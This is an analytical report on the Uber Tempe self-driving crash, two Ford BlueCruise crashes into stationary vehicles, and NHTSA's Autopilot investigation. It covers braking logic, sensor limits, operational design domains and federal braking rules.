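Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber did this to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms.

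If the hazard remained after the second was up, the software braked to its limits only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually, even if hard braking would have made the impact less severe. Together these rules almost ruled out hard braking in the worst cases, because a collision that needed more than 7 m/s² to avoid would need even more a second later, unless the pedestrian had moved clear or the operator had acted.

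According to the NTSB, the system did not alert the operator when it began suppressing braking. The alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. IEEE Spectrum, however, described the system as alerting the operator while it suppressed braking.

### Room to stop

At the first detection the car was travelling at 44.3 mph, or 19.8 m/s. The stopping distance within Uber's own limits comes in two parts:

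- Braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to build up to its maximum. In that time the car covers 25.4 metres and slows to 14.9 m/s.
- At a constant 7 m/s², stopping from 14.9 m/s takes another 14.9² ÷ (2 × 7) = 15.9 metres.

The total is about 41 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. To stop short of Herzberg, the system therefore had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before impact. (The NTSB also gives a figure of 2.1 seconds, but that is how long the car takes to stop from 44 mph under full braking.)

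The car had detected the pedestrian by 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 107 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped with gentle braking of less than 2 m/s². At 3.9 seconds it was 74 metres away. The label first changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, when about 50 metres remained, based on the logged speeds. Even then, a correct prediction would have allowed the car to stop without exceeding its limits.

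At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If the system had braked immediately, within the limits Uber had set, it would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road. At that rate, it would need about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph if the brakes acted instantly. Real brakes take a few tenths of a second to act, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at perhaps 10 to 20 mph. The one-second delay, which drew a lot of criticism, therefore made less difference than Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up.

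The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking (AEB), which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its AEB would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision in 17 variations and cutting the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. In most of the 17, the car did not have to stop completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

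Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors. The AEB's pedestrian function also had a stated upper speed of 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed at that moment. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy that pushed a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. This is decent evidence that a production safety system could handle the situation in which Uber's software failed.

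### Inside every declared limit

Uber had restricted its testing around Tempe by road, speed, weather and surface.

| Condition | Uber's limit | At the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Routes Uber had mapped in advance | An 11.2-mile test loop |
| Speed | Up to 45 mph | 44.8 mph at most in the last six seconds |
| Road type | Urban and rural roads, no highways | City street with a 45 mph limit |
| Weather | No heavy rain or snow | No rain or snow |
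| Road surface | No accumulated snow | Dry |
| Light | No restriction | Night, with street lighting |

The software would engage only on the designated route, while the operator was responsible for conditions such as bad weather. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the permitted conditions expressly included night and twilight.

Only the road type is debatable. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called Mill Avenue "a divided highway" in a statement attached to the report, and "highway" can mean several things, as it can in Tesla's manual. But Uber had mapped this street and its cars had driven the loop about 50,000 times, so it plainly considered the street part of the ODD.

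No declared limit was breached, then, and the remaining question is whether some additional entry would have kept the car away from Herzberg.

### Four entries Uber could have added

A ban on driving at night is easy to write using PAS 1883, and it would have prevented this crash. Landsberg noted that nearly 75% of pedestrian deaths happen in darkness, which is another safety reason for such a ban. But it would also have ruled out a large share of the test programme. The shift table in the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* shows that five of the ten operator teams in Tempe worked until 10:30 p.m. or later.

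Darkness probably did not cause the software's failure, though. Lidar and radar do not depend on daylight, and they detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact. She appears in the car's video only for the last two seconds. A daylight image might have helped the software settle on the right label, but Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through newer software, which by Uber's account identified her as a pedestrian in time. If so, the data recorded that night contained enough information to identify her, and a ban on night driving would have prevented the crash mainly by keeping the car off the road when she crossed.

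PAS 1883 also lets a developer exclude pedestrians. The city of Tempe counted 66 of them in 24 hours along about 500 feet of Mill Avenue, on a day when a nearby concert probably raised the number. The stretch was quiet for a city, but it still had pedestrians every day. Excluding them would have ended testing on ordinary streets and removed much of the reason for testing. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that two types of crash made up about 60% of fatal collisions involving human drivers on urban roads with limits up to 45 mph, including in Tempe's county: cars running off the road or hitting fixed objects, and cars hitting pedestrians or cyclists. The developer would also have to apply the exclusion beforehand, by choosing roads where nobody walks.

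Mid-block crossing is closer to the actual weakness. The published lists do not cover how road users behave, so Uber would have had to add this entry itself. Excluding the behaviour would have relied on pedestrians to follow the rules. The median already had four signs prohibiting crossing there, but a brick pattern between them looked like a path. The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet away in one direction and 2,700 feet in the other. According to Landsberg, more than 70% of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections. To work, the exclusion would have had to limit the cars to roads with fences or barriers, which few city streets have.

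Test scenarios can expose this weakness without any change to the ODD. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports tests of the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users who crossed away from a crosswalk. The system collided with them in 78 of 99 runs, braking late and too softly. In 15 of the 21 runs without a collision, the car simply passed the crossing point first.

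The last candidate is a person pushing a bicycle. Uber's software had labels for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, none of which fitted Herzberg neatly. The NTSB does not explain why her label kept changing, but the bicycle she was pushing is an obvious possible cause. Under ISO 21448, the standard on hazardous behaviour without a malfunction, it would be a triggering condition. No published operating-domain attribute covers what a pedestrian pushes or carries. Excluding people pushing bicycles from the operating domain would barely limit the car's operation, since such encounters are rare, but the car could apply the exclusion only after recognising a person with a bicycle, which it failed to do. Someone with a pram or a shopping trolley might cause the same problem.

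Under the test used here, night and pedestrians are standard attributes, and excluding either could have ruled out the crash, but also a great deal of ordinary driving. No standard attribute describes the pedestrian's changing label or the rules that made the changes so harmful.

### What the board blamed

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, because she was distracted throughout the trip by her personal phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from about six seconds before the impact until one second before. The board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. In a re-enactment at the same hour of night, a police officer driving slowly towards the spot could see a colleague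 with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

The board found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and doing too little to stop them from becoming complacent and no longer watching a machine that usually worked. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The board also cited Herzberg for crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transportation department for insufficient oversight of testing.

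The NTSB devoted much of its analysis to Uber but put the operator first in its findings on the cause. Some later accounts change that order. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) states that the board found Uber's safety culture to be the most likely cause. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, as *What's my role?* (2024) recounts.

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees and a technical team for system safety, but no operational safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management. In autumn 2017 the division went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera recorded each operator, but supervisors seldom reviewed the video. In the reviews they did between April 2017 and February 2018,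 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had completed the loop 73 times in autonomous mode.

### Uber's changes and the re-run

Uber suspended road testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different software. The new version keeps an object's tracking history when its label changes, and can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and raised the limit on jerk from 5 to 20 m/s³. Volvo's automatic emergency braking now stays on while Uber's system drives.

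With the faster build-up, no delay and the same 7 m/s² maximum, a car that recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit Herzberg at a little over 20 mph instead of 39 mph. Preventing the crash required an earlier prediction. Uber reported that, in a simulation, its September 2018 software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking with more than four seconds left. By the arithmetic above, the car would then have had ample distance to stop even under the old braking limits.

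The result is plausible, but the simulation cannot show whether keeping the tracking history would have saved Herzberg if her label had gone on changing. The new version recognised her as a pedestrian, which the old one never did, and it contained other changes as well. Uber also ran the simulation itself, months after engineers had learned exactly which encounter the software had failed to handle.

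Uber also tightened its ODD, cutting the top speed to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Lower speed makes any impact less severe, but it would not have corrected the old software's predictions. With the same 1.2-second warning at 25 mph, the car would have had only 13 metres in which to stop, and it would have needed about 16 under the old limits. The old system would therefore still have classified the situation as an emergency and withheld braking.

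### Perception, prediction or safety culture

This crash may not count as a perception failure, because the sensors detected Herzberg in good time and the rules that led to the crash were about predicting her path. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety, describes the crash as a breakdown between perceiving and acting, compounded by weak oversight.

The NTSB counts detection, classification and path prediction together as "system perception", but that definition does not show which fault caused the crash. If the software had kept a steady "pedestrian" label, even the old version might have predicted her crossing from her velocity. The label changes would also have mattered far less if the prediction software had coped with uncertain labels. Either repair might have prevented the crash, so it probably took both faults to cause it.

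Prediction was the worse of the two faults, because engineers should expect labels to change. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system that labelled 47 of 48 tracked objects correctly for most of the time they were in view, but its label for a single object could still pass through several classes as its estimate of the object's size grew. The paper proposes favouring the class that is most probable across the object's whole history, whereas Uber's software discarded that history each time the label changed. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) found that classification and tracking also became intermittent just before the 2023 Cruise pedestrian crash.

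Researchers have since worked on how perception passes its estimates to prediction. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) observes that most forecasting methods use only the most likely estimate from perception and ignore its uncertainty. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) found that a leading forecasting model gave well-behaved predictions for a car labelled as a car, but far more uncertain ones when the same car was labelled "pedestrian". Giving the model the probability of every class improved its predictions when labels were wrong, with no loss of overall accuracy. A system built this way could have kept some probability on "pedestrian" throughout, and so allowed for the possibility that Herzberg was crossing.

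Blaming prediction instead of perception makes little difference to the ODD, since none of its attributes describes either fault. The argument from safety culture is stronger here. Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, argued in *Uber declares itself devoted to safety* that before returning to the road, Uber had to show that it had a very good system of safety drivers, not a perfect car, since nobody has one. On that view, prototypes will always misread some pedestrians, and the failure in Tempe was the lack of an effective backup when the software did.

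That explains why nobody caught the error, but not why the software made it. Safety culture is also relevant to the design, because Uber knew about jaywalkers. Its training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. The software on the same cars could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk of mid-block crossing when testing in a city.

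A systematic hazard analysis could have exposed the mismatch before anyone was hurt. Uber published a safety report in November 2018, which the safety engineer Philip Koopman reviewed in *uber atg safety report* (2018). He welcomed the company's plan to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, but found nothing in the documents that looked like a formal one. He also objected that Uber, like many other developers, was still relying on road testing to find problems.

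## Stationary vehicles on highways: Culver City, San Antonio and Philadelphia

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stopped vehicles on US highways at more than 70 mph, eight days apart, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, at night and in clear weather, on roads Ford had approved for it. Neither car braked. The Ford in the second crash registered the car in front of it only 0.4 seconds before impact, whereas Uber's test car had tracked Elaine Herzberg for more than five seconds. Ford had also designed adaptive cruise control (ACC), one of the functions that might have slowed its cars, to ignore stopped vehicles at those speeds.

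### Why a stopped car resembles a bridge on radar

Radar measures how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing. For a car travelling at 70 mph, the gap to a truck doing 60 mph closes at 10 mph, which shows that the truck is moving. The gap to a stopped car closes at 70 mph, but so does the gap to every road sign, bridge support and crash barrier, so closing speed can't distinguish the car from these objects. Position is of limited help because car radars locate objects coarsely. They measure height poorly, which may have mattered at Williston, and a sideways error of two degrees shifts the measured position of an object 100 metres away by 3.5 metres, nearly the width of a lane.

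A camera can distinguish a car from a bridge by its shape, but at night it may detect little more than a pair of small lights. Manufacturers therefore combine cameras with radar. On the Mach-E, as the NTSB explains in its 2026 report on the two crashes, the forward collision warning could sound for a moving object that only the radar had detected. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) needed high confidence from radar and camera together. Because radar produces false detections of fixed objects, manufacturers may delay or withhold AEB for a stationary vehicle when only radar has detected it.

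This caution reduces false braking, which can itself cause a crash when a car brakes hard at 70 mph with traffic close behind. Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs, bridges and barriers for every stopped vehicle it meets in its own lane. If the software mistakes one in 1,000 of those objects for a vehicle, the car will brake for nothing ten times for each time it brakes for a real obstacle. As with the Tesla at Williston, reducing false braking means missing more real obstacles.

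The choice is harder at higher speeds because the software has to make it while the obstacle is much farther away, where the sensors are less reliable. With full braking of 1 g after a 0.2-second delay, a car needs about 80 feet to stop from 45 mph and about 210 feet from 75 mph.

### The 65 mph rule

Above 65 mph, Ford's ACC did not slow for a stationary vehicle, even one the sensors had detected. Ford defined "stationary" as never detected moving, so the rule did not cover a car that braked to a halt while the sensors were tracking it. Ford told the NTSB it was concerned about false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge abutments, and about the effect of sudden braking on surrounding traffic. Below 65 mph, ACC could respond, but only if the sensor data indicated with high enough confidence that the object was a hazard.

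The rule is defensible as engineering, because ACC is a convenience, AEB is a backstop, and the driver of a Level 2 car must watch the road. But Ford did not tell drivers about it. In the owner's manual, Ford warned that ACC "is not a crash warning or avoidance system" but did not mention that, above 65 mph, ACC would not slow for stationary vehicles. Ford also let drivers use BlueCruise hands-free at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph a driver was permitted to take both hands off the wheel even though ACC would not slow for a vehicle already stopped in the lane.

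A careful reader of the manual might also have expected AEB to respond to a stopped car, because the system was described as able to detect stationary vehicles and work up to the Mach-E's top speed. According to the manual, though, darkness and other conditions might degrade AEB, and one warning concerned "vehicles at night without tail lights". The NTSB called the manual's information "somewhat conflicting". After the crashes, Ford representatives told investigators they would not expect any current AEB system based on radar and camera to reach the confidence needed to brake, given the combination of high speed, darkness, a stationary vehicle and other cars manoeuvring nearby.

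### Culver City and the car that moves away

In 2018, a Tesla running on Autopilot hit a fire truck parked on a freeway in Culver City, California, after the car ahead changed lanes. In this situation, which test engineers call a "cut-out", the car ahead hides the obstacle from the driver, and often from the sensors, until it moves aside.

ACC can make a cut-out worse. When a slower car ahead leaves the lane and the system treats the path as clear, ACC speeds up towards the set speed. If the sensors have not detected the obstacle, or the software has filtered it out as roadside clutter, the car accelerates towards it.

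As in its other investigations of Level 2 crashes, the NTSB attributed the Culver City crash partly to the driver's inattention, caused by overreliance on the automation. It inferred this because he did not respond to an obvious hazard, although an attentive driver would have had time to react. Crashes into parked emergency vehicles later became common enough for NHTSA to investigate them as a group.

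Restricting Autopilot to limited-access roads would have excluded the crossing trailers in Florida, but it would not have prevented this crash, because freeways are limited-access roads. Cut-outs are also hard to cover in standard tests. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, now tests cut-outs in which the hidden vehicle appears two or three seconds before a collision. But the test car travels at no more than 56 mph, and the hidden vehicle is moving, which makes it easier to notice than a parked fire truck.

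### San Antonio: twelve seconds of clear road

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit the back of a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone.

The road was straight, dry and lit, with a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Police video taken after the crash shows a hazard light flashing, and a stretched filament in one bulb indicates that either the brake light or the parking light was lit at impact. A woman driving ahead of the Ford in the same lane noticed the Honda in time to move over, although she did not remember seeing any lights on it. She estimated that she saw the collision in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later. The NTSB did not consider this a cut-out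 because her car was too far ahead to have hidden the Honda until the last moment.

The Ford's driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen three times, for between 1 and 1.6 seconds each, and at the road three times, for one second in total. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

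A camera on the steering column monitored the driver's gaze, but the system warned him only after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. It classed him as attentive during the last five seconds before the crash. It had warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and from these records the NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He was distracted well before the crash under Euro NCAP's driver-monitoring criteria, which call for detecting a total of 10 seconds of looking away within any 30 seconds and reset that count only after a two-second look at the road.

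Nobody knows what the car's sensors detected. The module that should have stored the radar and camera data recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. Data from other modules show that AEB was switched on and that the car never requested braking. The radar may have detected the Honda and the software rejected it, or neither sensor may have detected it. At 74.7 mph, ACC would not have slowed for the Honda in either case.

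The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Ford driver's failure to respond, because he was distracted and relied too much on the automation. It also named two contributing factors, the inability of the Ford's system, including AEB, to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position. The board could not determine why the Honda had stopped there, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit.

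### Philadelphia: detected at 0.4 seconds

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Long-running roadworks had left only a 4.5-foot shoulder on the left and none on the right. A Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone and pushed it into the Prius. Both men died. One was standing beside the Elantra and the other was getting out of it.

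A curve and a slight crest limited the view to about 524 feet, which gave the Ford's driver roughly 5 seconds at her speed. At 45 mph she would have had 7.9 seconds. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of her swerved around the stopped cars and crashed into the barriers. The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra from her for part of the approach, but the NTSB could not determine when it changed lanes.

This time the module worked and stored two seconds of data from before the crash, including data on the vehicle that the combined radar and camera system identified as being ahead in the lane.

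| Seconds before impact | Ford's speed (mph) | Vehicle ahead, according to the combined sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | 71 | Moving, 233 feet ahead and about 15 feet to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 71 to 72 | None |
| 0.4 | 72 | Stationary, 49 feet ahead; confidence 0 out of 5 |
| 0.2 | 72 | Stationary, 26 feet ahead; confidence 0 out of 5 |
| 0 | 72 | Stationary; confidence 0 out of 5; collision warning requested |

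The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, by then in the centre lane. For about the next second, the system registered nothing ahead, although the Elantra was between about 170 and 60 feet away. AEB required a confidence of 5, so it never activated. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to act, and the data do not show whether it sounded.

The forward camera registered no threat at any point, so the NTSB judged that the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from the radar. The camera's software did have images of the Elantra, though. One saved a second before impact is only 160 by 120 pixels, but a human can make out a car about 100 feet ahead and what appears to be a person standing next to it.

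By the time the system registered the Elantra, a less strict confidence threshold would have made very little difference. Full braking from 0.4 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed by about 5 mph. To stop in time, the Ford had to begin braking just under 200 feet away, a little less than two seconds before impact. That required an earlier detection, but the 65 mph rule would have kept ACC from acting on it.

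The driver had been drinking, and the board estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. An image from the monitoring camera shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The monitoring system recorded her as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. Investigators had a different driver in another Mach-E look at a phone held in the same place, and the system classed this as looking through the windscreen every time.

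The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely from her phone. It listed her speed and Ford's poor integration of its speed-management function with BlueCruise as contributing factors. The NTSB did not mention the car's failure to detect the obstacle, as it did in the San Antonio statement, even though Philadelphia is the crash with sensor data documenting that failure. The omission probably reflects how much else went wrong that night and does not mean the NTSB found that detection worked.

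### Faster than anyone had tested

The NTSB found that the combination of a stationary vehicle, motorway speed and darkness was "likely outside the capabilities" of the collision warning and AEB on these cars. The evidence is indirect, because the board looked at the tests that safety organisations were running when Ford built the cars rather than testing the systems at such speeds itself.

| Organisation | Highest speed in its tests with a stopped car ahead |
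|---|---|
| NHTSA's consumer ratings | 45 mph for collision warning, 25 mph for AEB |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) | 25 mph for AEB |
| Euro NCAP | 50 mph |

The Mach-E did well in all three programmes. Good results at 50 mph are weak evidence of how the car would perform at 75 mph, when it has more than twice as much kinetic energy to shed, so the tests can't support a word much stronger than "likely". Ford's statement to investigators and the two seconds of data from Philadelphia support the same conclusion. The tests also support the board's finding that at 45 mph the Philadelphia car would have been more likely to warn its driver sooner or to reduce the force of the crash.

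Testers have since raised their test speeds. IIHS raised its maximum to 43 mph in 2025, and in Euro NCAP's current protocol, a car using adaptive cruise control approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 81 mph. A car with a rule like Ford's would presumably do badly in that test above 65 mph, and buyers could learn from the result what the Mach-E's manual left out.

### Were the Fords inside their domain?

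Ford allowed hands-free driving with BlueCruise only on limited-access roads that it had mapped in detail, which it calls Blue Zones. The car enforced this limit itself, a safeguard the NTSB had asked other manufacturers to add after the Williston crash. The table compares the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes with Ford's limits.

| Condition | Ford's limit for hands-free use | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
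|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Blue Zone | Inside | Inside |
| Speed | Up to 80 mph | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Lane width | Set minimum and maximum | 12 feet; inside | 11 feet; inside |
| Lane markings | Visible on both sides | Inside | Inside |
| Roadworks | Allowed, if lanes stay open and wide enough | None | Inside |
| Posted speed limit | No restriction | 5 mph over | 27 mph over |

The manual's warning about vehicles without tail lights does not clearly apply to either crash. The Honda's lights were probably on. In Philadelphia, the driver of a passing car saw a stopped sedan with its hazard lights flashing, and the Elantra's side lights were either lit or reflecting the Ford's headlights. (Researchers have tested what flashing lights do to camera-based detection, but neither car's data show whether they had any effect here.)

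Driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone was illegal but did not breach the declared domain. Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, and the posted limit mattered only if the driver chose Intelligent ACC, a version of cruise control that takes speed limits from signs and maps. Intelligent ACC let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB inferred that it was off in Philadelphia because the car was going faster than 65 mph, the maximum it would have allowed in a 45 mph zone. This assumes that the camera had read the roadside signs. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, which would have permitted 75 mph, and no module recorded which limit the car was using.

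Ford could easily have made the work zone an ODD limit. PAS 1883 includes roadworks, and these were well marked. The first 45 mph sign stood 5,217 feet before the crash site, about 50 seconds away at the Ford's speed, and more followed on both sides of the road. A car that can read signs would have plenty of time to hand back control. The restriction would also cause drivers little inconvenience, since work zones with reduced limits make up a small part of most journeys.

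Roadworks did not cause the detection failure, and the Elantra would have been just as hard to detect a mile farther on. But excluding work zones like this one from hands-free driving would have prevented the crash, and not purely by coincidence. There is almost no shoulder, so a car that breaks down has to stop in a lane, which makes stopped vehicles more likely there. The NTSB did not make this argument, but it listed hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits among the deficiencies in Ford's design.

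### Could speed and a stationary object form a limit?

There were no roadworks at the San Antonio crash site, so an ODD entry that covered both crashes would have to address the actual weakness, which is encountering a stationary vehicle at high speed. Such an entry might prohibit hands-free driving above 65 mph when a stationary vehicle is ahead in the lane. The car can always check its own speed, but it cannot apply a limit based on a stationary vehicle, or a pedestrian's dark coat, that it has not detected.

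The remaining option is a limit on speed alone. A ceiling of 65 mph for hands-free driving would add about seven minutes per 100 miles on a road with a 70 mph limit, a small burden compared with a ban on driving at night. It would also have kept hands-free driving within the speeds at which Ford's ACC could respond to a stopped car.

It probably would not have saved anyone. Even below 65 mph, ACC needed a confident detection, and in Philadelphia the confidence was zero when the Elantra was less than 50 feet away. A maximum speed based on the car's performance in tests would have been about 50 mph. That would have ruled out using BlueCruise in nearly all free-flowing motorway traffic, which is what people buy it for.

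Both crashes therefore get the second answer on the test used here, because the standard speed attribute could have excluded them, but only by also excluding a great deal of ordinary driving. They also get the fourth answer, because no published attribute describes a rule for ignoring vehicles that the sensors have never detected moving, or the software's confidence threshold for braking.

The NTSB nevertheless favours speed limits of this kind. It wants the federal guidelines it requested to tie maximum speeds to what the whole system can do, including its AEB. It called the 113 mph that Ford allowed with hands on the wheel "clearly excessive". It also asked Ford to keep AEB switched on whenever BlueCruise is running, since drivers could turn it off, and to reduce how far Intelligent ACC may exceed the posted limit. Neither request would change the 65 mph rule. Stating that rule plainly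 in the manual would have been easier than making any of these changes, but few owners would have read it.

### The federal braking standard

The alternative to limiting speed is to require better braking. In May 2024, two months after the Philadelphia crash, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires AEB on new cars and light trucks and sets minimum performance for it. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph, AEB must activate, but the standard does not specify how much it must slow the car.

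Both Fords were in the upper range. To illustrate what the standard might have achieved, the NTSB used the example of a car that starts braking 146 feet from the obstacle, the latest a compliant car could brake at 62 mph. At 74 mph, this car would still hit the obstacle, but at about 39 mph. According to a study the board cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. The rule does not require braking that early at 74 mph, however, and a car that began braking 50 feet away would also comply, with far less benefit. In Philadelphia, a compliant car travelling at the posted 45 mph would have had to stop short of the Elantra.

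The standard covers less than its title suggests. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the vehicle ahead must be in the same lane and facing the same way, which leaves out trailers crossing the road, as at Williston. The standard also governs AEB but not ACC, so a manufacturer could keep a rule like Ford's and rely on last-moment emergency braking.

Carmakers opposed the rule from the start. Harris and colleagues recount that the industry's main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider it in June 2024 and went to court in January 2025. The group's president had predicted that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

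The deadline in force is September 1, 2029, or a year later for small manufacturers, under NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the lightly amended final rule. The agency has so far only proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031, despite the headline of its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, published on November 24, 2026. It is taking comments on the proposal, including on how often AEB brakes unnecessarily and how dangerous that is.

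NHTSA's reason for the delay was that in preliminary tests of 2025 model-year cars, AEB had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Those cars are three model years newer than the two Fords. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers now fit AEB to nearly all the light vehicles they sell in the United States, so the problem is not that cars lack it.

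Safety campaigners draw the opposite conclusion from the same shortfall. Cathy Chase, the president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, responded the same day in the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The statement, quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026), calls the proposal "an unnecessary delay" and particularly confounding when the Department of Transportation is speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles that depend on automatic braking. If NHTSA adopts the proposal, manufacturers could sell new cars whose AEB does not respond to a stopped vehicle at motorway speed until late 2031.

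## Hundreds of crashes at once: the federal Autopilot investigation and crash databases

In August 2021, NHTSA grouped eleven crashes into one investigation. The earliest was in January 2018, when a Tesla hit a parked fire truck in Culver City. By the time the agency closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. Nearly a third of the crashes it considered relevant were losses of control on slippery roads, a hazard that an operational design domain (ODD) can exclude with an entry for road surface, but NHTSA recorded no deaths in that group. All 13 fatal crashes in its main categories were frontal collisions, in which the car drove into something in its path, and an ODD limit would have prevented only some of them.

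### Sixteen crashes at emergency scenes and roadworks

In each of the eleven original crashes, a Tesla using Autopilot or adaptive cruise control (ACC) hit a vehicle at a scene that emergency crews were attending. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), most of the crashes happened after dark, and the scenes had markings such as emergency lights, flares, cones and an illuminated arrow board. People easily notice such markings at night. The Associated Press reported that the agency sent Tesla an 11-page letter asking how its cars detect flashing lights, flares and reflective vests, and how they respond in low light. In October 2021, NHTSA also asked about software updates intended to improve detection of emergency lights in the dark.

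NHTSA upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis in June 2022. It dropped one of the eleven crashes, because the vehicle the Tesla hit had been parked out of traffic with no lights on, and added six others. Some of these involved crash attenuator trucks, which carry a crushable cushion at the back to protect road crews. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) gives these findings for the resulting 16 crashes:

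- All 16 happened on controlled-access highways.
- Where video existed, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds before impact. At 70 mph, that is about 820 feet.
- The forward collision warning activated in most of the crashes, immediately before impact.
- Automatic emergency braking (AEB) intervened in about half.
- On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact.

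The warnings suggest that in most cases the sensors detected the obstacle, but much later than a person could have. One likely reason is that radar has difficulty distinguishing a stopped vehicle from a bridge or sign. Autopilot's late shutdown does not keep a crash out of the federal count, because manufacturers must report any crash in which the system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds.

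In the eleven crashes with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine had received no alert from the driver-monitoring system until the final minute before impact, and four of those nine received none at all during that stretch of Autopilot use. The drivers were apparently meeting the car's requirement to hold the wheel.

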